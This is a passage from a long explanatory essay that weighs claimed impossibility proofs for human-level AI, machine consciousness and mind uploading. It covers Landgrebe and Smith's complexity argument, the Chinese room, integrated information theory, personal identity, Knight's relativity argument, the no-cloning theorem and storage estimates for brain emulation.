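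The two forecasters aren't equally good in the real world, because the eight histories aren't equally likely there. If each morning has a 90% chance of being like the one before, the first forecaster is right 90% of the time and the second 10%. The theorem is correct, but it describes an average over every conceivable world, including those where past experience is useless, and people do no better than chance on that average either.

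Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, proves a related result about general intelligence. Suppose a machine scores between 0 and 1 on each of a finite list of tasks. Its average score depends on how common each task is. Majumdar shows that the lowest average anyone can produce by changing how common the tasks are equals the machine's score on its worst task:

lowest possible average = lowest single score.

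The proof is that an average can't be lower than the lowest score, and it equals the lowest score when the worst task is the only one. A machine that scores 0.9 on translation, 0.8 on programming and 0.1 on juggling averages 0.6 if the three are equally common, but 0.1 if juggling is its only task. So a machine is general for every mix of tasks only if it does well on every task on the list.

People aren't general in this sense either, as Majumdar accepts. They routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is easy for machines. He concludes that calling a machine generally intelligent has no definite meaning until we specify the tasks, how common they are, and how much time and computing power the machine may use. That demand is reasonable, and anyone comparing machines with people can meet it by listing the things people do.

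Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy general intelligence, but his proof doesn't show this. Suppose a machine must succeed on at least 95% of tasks to count as generally intelligent. It no longer qualifies if more than 5% of the tasks are replaced by one it can't do. But a machine that succeeded on all the original tasks would still qualify if only 1% were replaced.

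### A reasoner that is never wrong

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Everything depends on how they define them:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may say "don't know".
- People *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at a *human level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

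The simplest version of the proof works like Penrose's argument from the halting problem. A system A judges whether computer programs eventually stop. Consider this program:

*If A says that this program stops, run forever. Otherwise, stop.*

An accurate A can never output that this program stops, so the program does stop. Anyone who trusts A can prove this, but A can't give that answer, so A doesn't reason at a human level. As with Lucas's machine, improving A only produces a new system with the same weakness.

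A second version of the theorem extends the problem to questions about whether a program stops within a time limit. Choose any limit T, say a trillion steps, and consider a program that stops if A answers that it won't stop within T steps, and otherwise runs forever. If A gave that answer quickly, the program would stop before the limit and the answer would be wrong. Someone who trusts A can see at once that the program won't stop in time, while A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps.

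The same argument works if we replace the machine with a mathematician, Alice, who never makes a mistake and whose colleagues know it. A program asks her whether it will stop, then runs forever if she says yes and stops if she says anything else. Alice can't say yes without making a mistake, so the program stops, and her colleagues can prove that it does. By this definition, Alice doesn't reason at a human level. Whiteley's sentence about Lucas works the same way.

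The theorem doesn't apply to real people because they make mistakes, and a machine that also makes mistakes could match them. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim otherwise. They distinguish their result from Penrose's and Lucas's, and point out that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### A game against an opponent who can read the code

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) presents an impossibility theorem from game theory. The theorem concerns AI that is better than people, so it wouldn't rule out strong AI even if all its assumptions held.

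The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. In a version with ten turns, stopping at the first turn gives the first player 2 points and the second player 1. Stopping at the second turn gives them 1 and 4, at the third 4 and 3, at the fourth 3 and 6, and so on. The total keeps growing, but at each turn a player gets more points by stopping than by letting the other stop at the next turn.

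On the last turn, stopping gives the second player 12 points and continuing gives 11, so a player who wants the most points stops. Knowing this, the first player should stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. The standard solution is therefore to stop at once, for a total of 3 points. In experiments with long games of this kind, most people continue for several turns and earn more.

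Ismail calls an AI superhuman if it beats a representative human in at least one game, never loses to that human in any game, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average. He assumes that the human can read the AI's code and so knows its strategy, that the human chooses the best response to it, and that the AI can't predict what the human will do. In a game where players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, an AI that nearly always stops at once will earn less than ordinary players, so it isn't superhuman. But if its strategy is to continue for a while, the human can see this in the code and stop one turn earlier. Over repeated games in which they swap roles, the human earns more than the AI.

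A human champion would lose in the same way to an opponent who could read her mind. Ismail acknowledges that a superhuman AI might exist if any one of the three assumptions does not hold. He uses the theorem to argue that governments should keep AI research widely accessible and strictly regulate the digital cloning of brains.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the most direct claim that strong AI is impossible. In their October 2026 paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they restate and defend an argument from their earlier book. It has nothing to do with computing speed:

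1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer can reproduce the behaviour of human intelligence.

They call a system complex if its parts depend on each other, energy keeps flowing through it, and it evolves, so that even the set of states it can be in changes. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture.

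Their formal argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one example for long enough gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. In a bottle of still water, a single molecule eventually spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so its long-run behaviour matches a snapshot of all the molecules. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round:

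½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05.

But a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. The growth factor per round is

√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

which is a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have an average of about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the average, and only about one player in seven comes out ahead.

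AI systems that learn are trained on past data. A system's score on those data reliably predicts its later performance only if new situations come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations unlike any before, so no training score guarantees that a system will do well afterwards.

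That is true, but a missing guarantee doesn't show that the system will fail. People have no guarantee either, since they too have only past experience to learn from and face the same changing world. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They don't explain how the brain does it or why a machine couldn't, and as strict materialists they can't appeal to anything non-physical.

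The gamble doesn't support the third step of their argument either. It is non-ergodic, but a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely, and a computer can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems can't be treated so easily. If so, the obstacle is some feature other than non-ergodicity, and they still have to prove that this feature makes the systems impossible to model mathematically.

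### Their answers to Deutsch and to benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also reject the theoretical arguments that favour strong AI. One of these uses the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. They reply that the theorems don't show that training will find the right network, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function. The first reply is correct, because proving that a network exists doesn't provide a method for finding it.

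Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They also argue that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the brain's surroundings, and nobody can measure all that. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world and couldn't predict that world.

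The measurement problem would prevent anyone from copying a brain particle by particle, but strong AI doesn't require such a copy. The other objection would apply to the original brain too, which also follows one path and can't predict the world. If a simulation coped as well as the person did, it would be strong AI. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can discover a model of a complex system's dynamics, but they say explicitly that they don't claim the dynamics are uncomputable once known.

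Their case against benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems, is stronger. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in published software, and the best systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that several developers' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a later test designed to limit such memorization, leading models at first scored about 23%.

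Remembering solutions raises a model's score, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct answers, which lowers it. SWE-bench Pro also contains longer and harder tasks, so memorisation accounts for only part of the lower scores, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge.

They find similar problems with other tests. Some commercial models could fill in wrong answer options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith accept that none of this supports their own thesis. A faulty test can't show whether a machine is intelligent.

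### Does a machine need a perfect model?

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied to Landgrebe and Smith's book, and most of the reply also applies to their new paper. He distinguishes two claims that he finds mixed together in it:

- *Epistemic Cannot*: nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- *Logical Cannot*: there can't be any such method.

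Landgrebe and Smith claim that strong AI is logically impossible but, according to Rapaport, show only that it is practically impossible with current mathematics. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and they give no comparable derivation. They say that a suitable new method would have to be a greater advance than calculus, and cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled out such an advance. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

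The book also compares strong AI to a perpetual motion machine. Well-tested laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion, and anyone can check the derivation. No known law does the same for general intelligence, as the AI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel point out in a passage Rapaport quotes. Rapaport describes the kind of impossibility Landgrebe and Smith argue for as "so difficult that it might as well be impossible".

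His other objection is that a machine wouldn't need the perfect model that Landgrebe and Smith say it can't have. For self-driving cars, they ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than human drivers do would be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith also say that a machine without an adequate model of language might miss a pun or respond badly in an emergency, but so might a person.

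Engineers often build things they can't model exactly. Rapaport noted that Landgrebe and Smith's examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers. A partial model may even work better than a complete one, since an animal that noticed everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Rapaport thought the language models of 2024 only appeared to reason, but he expected progress to come from combining them with other methods. He said that nobody had shown the abilities they lacked to be uncomputable.

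His objection also weakens the revised 2026 argument. If people get by with partial models of a complex world, a machine could match them with partial models of its own. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that every model a machine could acquire must be worse than the one in a person's head.

### Forecasting as a test

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed material, which developers couldn't have used in training, will show that machines can't cope with anything new. Forecasting contests come close to such tests. Their questions concern elections, wars, markets and other products of complex systems, and the answers can't leak into the training data because the events haven't happened yet.

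In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that no AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

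Neither team needed an exact model of world politics to do this well. The bots and the professionals both relied on partial knowledge and past patterns, and used them about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that any system that learns from past data will fail in a non-ergodic environment.

Forecasting is only one skill. Each question has precise wording and a closing date, and a forecaster doesn't have to act on the answer or carry out a long project. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, the best AI agents still fail more often than they succeed.

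## Do arguments about consciousness forbid a conscious machine or an upload?

Arguments about consciousness can't rule out strong AI in the sense of machines that perform as well as people, because a machine can forecast elections as well as a professional whether or not it feels anything. They do matter for strong AI in Searle's sense, the claim that the right program would give a computer a mind. They also matter for uploading, because a person whose emulation had no experiences would not have survived.

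### The Chinese room

The man in Searle's argument is Searle himself, shut in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI in Searle's sense is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
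3. So strong AI in Searle's sense is false.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, and still not understand Chinese.

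But a system inside the man's head isn't necessarily the man. The philosopher David Cole imagined asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't describe Searle. If anyone understands the questions, it is a second mind with its own memories and opinions, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence about that mind. Searle objected that the only evidence for a second mind is the quality of the answers, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding was the original question. The objection is fair, but it doesn't prove that there is no second mind.

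The brain-simulator reply, which supposes that the program copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, matters more for uploading. Searle answered by replacing the rulebook with a network of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse and the man opens and closes valves as the program directs. He said that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

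This version relies on a feeling that plumbing can't understand anything, rather than on what Searle himself would know. The scale of the example makes that feeling hard to trust. At one valve a second, the man would need about three million years to reproduce the 10¹⁴ or so synaptic signals in one second of thought. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. Waving a magnet does make such waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them.

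Searle later based his case on the general principle that manipulating symbols by their shapes is never enough to give them meaning. His opponents deny this principle, and he did not derive it from anything they accept.

Searle said that a machine could obviously think, since brains are machines. He thought an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too, and that a different chemistry might also work. He denied only that running a program could be enough by itself. If he was right, an upload on an ordinary computer would not be conscious, but engineers could still build a conscious machine of another kind.

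### Integrated information theory

Searle never specified which physical features of the brain produce a mind, but the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory specifies them mathematically. It identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself, to the extent that this power belongs to the whole system rather than to its separate parts. This quantity is called Φ (phi).

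A simple case shows the idea. Two switches each copy the other's position once a second. From their present positions you can work out both positions a second ago, which is 2 bits of information. Now cut the wires between them and feed in random noise instead. Each switch's position then tells you nothing about its own past, so the parts contribute 0 bits. In an early version of the theory,

Φ = 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

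If each switch copies its own position instead, the two switches work separately. The pair still gives 2 bits, but each switch gives 1 bit alone, so Φ = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. Later versions use a more complicated measure and require influence in both directions. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that a network in which signals only travel forward therefore has a Φ of zero, even if it does the same job as a network with a higher score.

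Under this theory, a system's behaviour doesn't show whether it is conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three small circuits that step through the same eight states in the same order and give the same output. Their wiring differs, so under the theory they have different causal structures and potentially different experiences.

An ordinary computer does badly by this standard because engineers build it from modules with limited connections between them. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that the physical machine would probably divide into many small parts with hardly any causal structure of their own, whatever software it runs. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a basic computer that perfectly simulates another small system, and concluded that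 the two do not have the same experience even though they behave identically. Tononi and Christof Koch had already extended the argument to uploading in *Consciousness* (2014), writing that computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would experience next to nothing".

Under the theory, a silicon chip whose physical connections closely matched a brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are, according to *What we are is more than what we do*. So even if the theory is true, it rules out conscious uploads only on ordinary computers.

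### How well has the theory done in tests?

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest test so far. Supporters of the two rival theories agreed in advance what each predicted and what would count as failure, and neutral teams did the experiments. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a leading part. Tononi's integrated information theory places consciousness mainly towards the back.

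The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds at a time while researchers recorded their brain activity. Some results matched Tononi's theory. In patients with electrodes inside the skull, researchers could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the brain, for about as long as the picture stayed on the screen. But the theory also predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for that whole time, and they didn't. Ferrante and colleagues say this contradicts the claim that the network's connections specify consciousness. The workspace theory failed too, because the front of the brain generally didn't show the predicted burst of activity when a picture disappeared.

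Supporters of integrated information theory count the first two results in its favour and accept that the synchronisation result went against it. Ferrante and colleagues note that theorists could also keep the mathematics, which is difficult to test directly, and change their account of the brain. More tests are under way. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares the theory with two others ahead of a second contest. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice.

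Success in these experiments wouldn't establish what the theory implies about computers, because they test which parts of a living brain matter, and theories that make the same predictions about brains could make different ones about computers. Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that for any network with feedback, engineers can in principle build a forward-only network that gives the same responses, including the same reports of what it sees. According to integrated information theory, the second network feels nothing, but no experiment that relies on such reports could detect the difference.

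Other critics object to what the theory counts as conscious. Aaronson calculated in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, a label other scientists thought unfair. The theory is also one of more than 200 theories of consciousness, according to a count cited in *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* (Bayne, 2025). A theory this disputed can't rule anything out as firmly as relativity can.

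### Does consciousness need a living body?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. On his account, a brain's most basic task is to keep its body alive, and experience arises from the brain's predictions about the state of that body. He also doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, the way programmers separate software from hardware. Seth considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

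The evidence for this view is suggestive. Every being we confidently call conscious is alive. But they all also evolved on Earth and contain carbon, and the examples don't show which of these features matters.

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what the parts are made of. They and their opponents can agree that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet and that a simulated computer really computes, but they disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or like computing.

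Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, defends the functionalist answer with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. Since each device does the same job, her behaviour never changes, and she goes on saying that she is conscious. By the end her brain contains no living cells. Chalmers considers three things that might have happened to her experience:

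- It vanished suddenly. Then replacing a single neuron, or even a piece of one, switched off a full mental life.
- It faded. Then at some stage she saw only in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that the sunset was as red as ever.
- It stayed. Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible.

This is an argument from plausibility, and Chalmers recognises that the other outcomes remain logically possible. Some people accept them. In 1980 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that Searle's view seems to imply you would go on talking just as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Under Tononi's integrated information theory, the outcome would also depend on where the devices do their computing. Chalmers allows them either to sit in place of the neurons or to send their work by radio to a computer. On Tononi's theory, a chip wired in like the neuron it replaces might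 preserve experience, but moving the work to a central computer would destroy it.

The thought experiment also assumes that a device can do everything a neuron does. Seth's supporters can reply that neurons burn fuel, repair themselves and respond to chemicals throughout the body, so a perfect substitute might have to be alive. The dispute is about whether such details affect consciousness.

Not all functionalists agree that a simulation would be enough for consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) argues that a program can reproduce a process at one level while the machine running it lacks the causal organisation that matters at another. A giant table listing a reply to every possible question would be an extreme case.

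Expert opinion also varies widely. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports that in 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%, while in 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said AI systems were already conscious.

### Would the upload be you?

An upload that is conscious and remembers your childhood might still be somebody else. Chalmers gives the example of a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, the twin's survival would not mean that Chalmers had survived.

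Non-destructive uploading makes it hard to dismiss the worry that an upload is only a copy of the original person. If a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming it, there are then two people, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If the scanner instead destroys the brain as it works, DigiDave is exactly as he was in the first case. If he wasn't Dave then, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could make him Dave.

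Gradual uploading suggests that a person could survive the process. If 1% of Dave's brain is replaced with equivalent circuits each month, he presumably survives the first month, and the next, and after 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. Anyone who thinks that Dave has died must either identify the month when he died or say that survival comes in degrees. The replacement could also be sped up to take hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which is destructive uploading.

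These two arguments reach opposite conclusions about destructive uploading, so at least one contains a mistake. Someone who thinks a person survives destructive uploading can treat non-destructive uploading as fission, an idea Chalmers takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On this view, Dave continues as both BioDave and DigiDave, though neither is identical to him, and this continuation is what matters in survival. Someone who thinks destructive uploading kills a person can reply that people survive gradual uploading because of its intermediate stages, which destructive uploading skips. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking the same of destructive uploading but says he would hesitate before trying it.

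Other philosophers are divided too. A 2009 survey of 931 philosophers asked about a teleporter that destroys a traveller and rebuilds him from new matter. Of those who responded, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that he survives, and 31% the view that he dies.

No experiment seems able to settle whether Dave survives the upload, because DigiDave would remember being Dave and say that he had survived whichever side is right. Two philosophers could agree about every atom and every experience involved and still disagree about whether Dave lived through it. A destructive upload may be a terrible choice for the person who undergoes it, but nothing in this dispute makes it physically impossible.

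### Knight's argument from relativity

Andrew Knight claims that physics does settle the matter. Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, argues that three assumptions contradict each other:

- *Supervenience*: some physical state is enough by itself to produce a person's conscious state.
- *Identity*: as that physical state develops, the conscious states it produces go on belonging to the same person.
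- *Copiability*: the physical state can exist again elsewhere, without stopping other copies from developing.

Suppose two copies of Alice's state start up at the same moment by Earth's clocks, one on Earth and one on Mars. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between the planets, so neither copy can affect the other during that time, and observers moving in different ways disagree about which started first. One copy opens her eyes in a red room and the other in a blue one. Knight asks which room Alice experiences.

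He argues that the answer can't be neither copy, because each state is enough to produce Alice. It can't be only one, because no signal could arrive in time to determine which copy, and "the first one" has no definite meaning. He also rules out both, because what Alice experiences on Earth can't depend on what is happening on Mars. At least one assumption must therefore be false.

The last step runs together two meanings of "both". Relativity does exclude a single experience that combines the red room with the blue one. It doesn't exclude one experience of red on Earth and a separate experience of blue on Mars, each depending only on what is nearby. Knight rejects this second possibility because he holds that the two are literally one person, with a single stream of experience:

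Alice on Earth = the original Alice

Alice on Mars = the original Alice

so Alice on Earth = Alice on Mars.

Yet one of them sees red and the other doesn't. This contradiction doesn't depend on the speed of light. It would also arise if the two copies woke up in neighbouring rooms, or in Newton's universe, where signals have no speed limit. Knight accepts that his analysis "need not depend on special relativity" and says that relativity helped make the argument clearer to him.

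The contradiction therefore depends on reading the Identity premise so strictly that a person can never branch. If copying Alice is a case of fission, each copy continues her life without being identical to the other, and the contradiction disappears.

Knight objects that arguments for fission assume that people can be copied, which he denies. But he is trying to derive a contradiction from copying, so he has to suppose that copying happens and show that every description of the result fails, including fission. His critics don't need to prove that fission ever occurs.

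Knight also argues that science would collapse without Identity, because a scientist who sets up an experiment must expect to be the same person who reads the result. Science does need reliable memories and records, but a copied scientist would have those, along with exactly one past, and long experiments already pass from one person to another. Knight adds that no experiment could falsify identity over time. That makes it unlike the premises behind the ban on faster-than-light signals, which physicists have tested to many decimal places.

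In Knight's second case, the copies run one after the other. Each begins in the same conscious state, with the same feeling of "now", and he infers that Alice must experience the two beginnings simultaneously. Her earlier experience would then depend on whether someone makes a later copy, so an effect would come before its cause. But two moments can feel the same without happening together, just as a clock shows noon on both Monday and Tuesday.

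His remaining defence is that giving up Identity doesn't rescue uploading, since without it there is no lasting "me" to upload. But if brain states can be copied, his argument would imply that nobody has this kind of identity even in ordinary life, so the upload would lack nothing that the original person had.

Knight's conclusion has become weaker. Knight (2019), in *Refuting Strong AI*, set out to prove that consciousness can't be algorithmic. Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, included identity over time in the definition of Supervenience, which seemed to leave Copiability as the only assumption to reject. He called mind uploading and computer consciousness "likely impossible". In the 2025 version, he lists Identity separately and concludes only that Identity or Copiability must be false. He still says that nobody will upload him, but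 he now allows that a computer could be conscious, provided its consciousness has no lasting identity.

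## Does anything rule out scanning and emulating a brain?

People will only have to decide whether an upload is conscious, or the same person as the original, if someone can make one. Most objections to scanning and emulating a brain are about how hard it is, but one appeals to a theorem.

### The no-cloning theorem

A quantum bit, or qubit, is a system with two distinguishable states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also be in a superposition, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. If α and β are real numbers, a measurement gives 0 with probability α² and 1 with probability β². According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can take a qubit in an arbitrary state and produce two qubits in that state.

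The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a machine correctly copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank qubit, so that |0⟩ becomes |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ becomes |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that a superposition of inputs gives the same superposition of outputs. The machine therefore turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

But two separate copies of the original would be

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

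The machine's output matches two true copies only if α or β is zero, in which case the original wasn't in a superposition. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, measuring two true copies would give different results half the time, whereas the machine's two qubits always give the same result.

The no-cloning theorem is as secure as quantum mechanics, but it rules out only a machine that can perfectly copy an arbitrary quantum state. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that the word "arbitrary" is necessary, because anyone who knows how to prepare a state can prepare it again. The theorem also allows imperfect copies, and it doesn't restrict the copying of ordinary information, since the machine in the proof copies 0s and 1s perfectly.

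The no-cloning theorem, which forbids copying an unknown quantum state, prevents uploading only if a person's mind depends on such states. A microscope can measure the position of a synapse and the number of receptors on it without cloning anything. Decoherence estimates for microtubules also suggest that superpositions in the brain don't last long enough to store a memory.

Even a mind that depended on unknown quantum states might be movable. Quantum teleportation transfers an unknown state from one qubit to another, and Aaronson notes that this necessarily destroys the original. So the no-cloning theorem would forbid backing up such a mind or putting it on an ordinary computer, but it wouldn't forbid moving the mind once into a quantum computer.

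### Aaronson's unclonable minds

Aaronson worked out a careful version of the idea that minds can't be copied. He suggests that the brain amplifies microscopic events that nobody could predict, even probabilistically. He doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer.

Aaronson's argument needs what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where there is no agreed way to assign probabilities. His example is whether people will make contact with aliens in the next 500 years. Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't be enough, since a computer with a source of random numbers can imitate it.

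He proposes that some qubits, which he calls freebits, have carried this kind of uncertainty since the Big Bang. A photon from a laser doesn't qualify, because somebody could have measured the laser beforehand and worked out the probabilities. A freebit must have no such measurable source anywhere in its history. Because of no-cloning, nobody can find out its state by measuring it without disturbing it.

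A freebit could affect a decision through a chain of small events. An electron in the brain absorbs a photon, which slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the pores that make a neuron fire. The channel opens when it would otherwise have stayed shut, the neuron fires, and other neurons follow. Biologists describe the opening of these channels with probabilities, but nobody knows whether that randomness comes from quantum events or only from ignorance of the details.

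It's also unclear whether freebits exist. Aaronson considers whether they could come from the cosmic microwave background, light that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, but he raises two problems. The hot gas that emitted the light might count as a measurable source, and a person shielded from the light deep in a mine would presumably become predictable. His proposal would be false if physicists could trace every qubit that reaches us back to a measurable source, and he says he remains sceptical of it.

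Even if Aaronson is right about freebits, this would only stop anyone from building a machine that reliably predicts what you will do. An upload only has to do something you might have done if a different photon had arrived. He also distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that can pass for human in conversation, so freebits are no obstacle to strong AI.

He took up the subject partly because he disliked hearing people dismiss uploading as crazy without giving a reason. On what physics allows, he calls believers in the Singularity the "scientific conservatives" because they only follow the usual view of the brain to its conclusion. He considers people who think uploading is impossible the radicals, and he wants them to name the physical fact that prevents it.

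### How much detail does an emulation need?

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, published in 2008 by the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, sorts possible emulations into eleven levels of detail. The coarsest treat the brain as a set of connected regions. Level 4 models individual neurons, their connections and their firing. Level 5 adds ion channels and electric currents, level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters, and level 7 adds proteins and the activity of genes. The remaining levels add the arrangement of proteins inside each cell, individual molecules and finally quantum effects. Most participants at the workshop that led to the roadmap guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough.

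Which biological details a faithful emulation needs is a central unresolved question, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The answer determines what the scanner must record. Electron microscopes, for example, show the shape of every connection but very little about which proteins are there.

Copying a person's outward behaviour wouldn't avoid the question. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory because it would reproduce the brain processes that store it.

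The required level also decides how much storage an emulation would take. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined by the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses already mentioned. For a level 4 model, list the synapses neuron by neuron, so that each entry needs only the number of the receiving neuron and the strength of the connection. A number up to 86 billion takes 37 bits. With eight bytes per entry, 27 bits are left for the strength, and the total is

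(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × 8 bytes = 0.8 to 8 petabytes.

That would fit on 40 to 400 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for a model of a mouse brain. At that rate, a model of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

Now suppose the emulation has to include the amount of every protein at every synapse, which is part of level 7. The neuroscientist Kenneth Miller, whom the biologist P. Z. Myers quotes in *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), puts the number of different proteins in a synapse at over 1,000. At two bytes for each protein, the total is

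(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × 2,000 bytes = 0.2 to 2 exabytes.

This is 250 times as much, but storage is still manageable at level 7, since the physics laboratory CERN already has about an exabyte of disk space. Storage would be hopeless if every atom mattered, because recording the positions of the brain's 10²⁶ or so atoms, at ten bytes each, would take 10²⁷ bytes, far more than all the world's computers can hold.

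The raw images are harder to store than the finished model. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least 250,000 times as much as the level 4 model. Compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold, and a laboratory could delete each batch after tracing the neurons in it.

### Jones on molecules and noise

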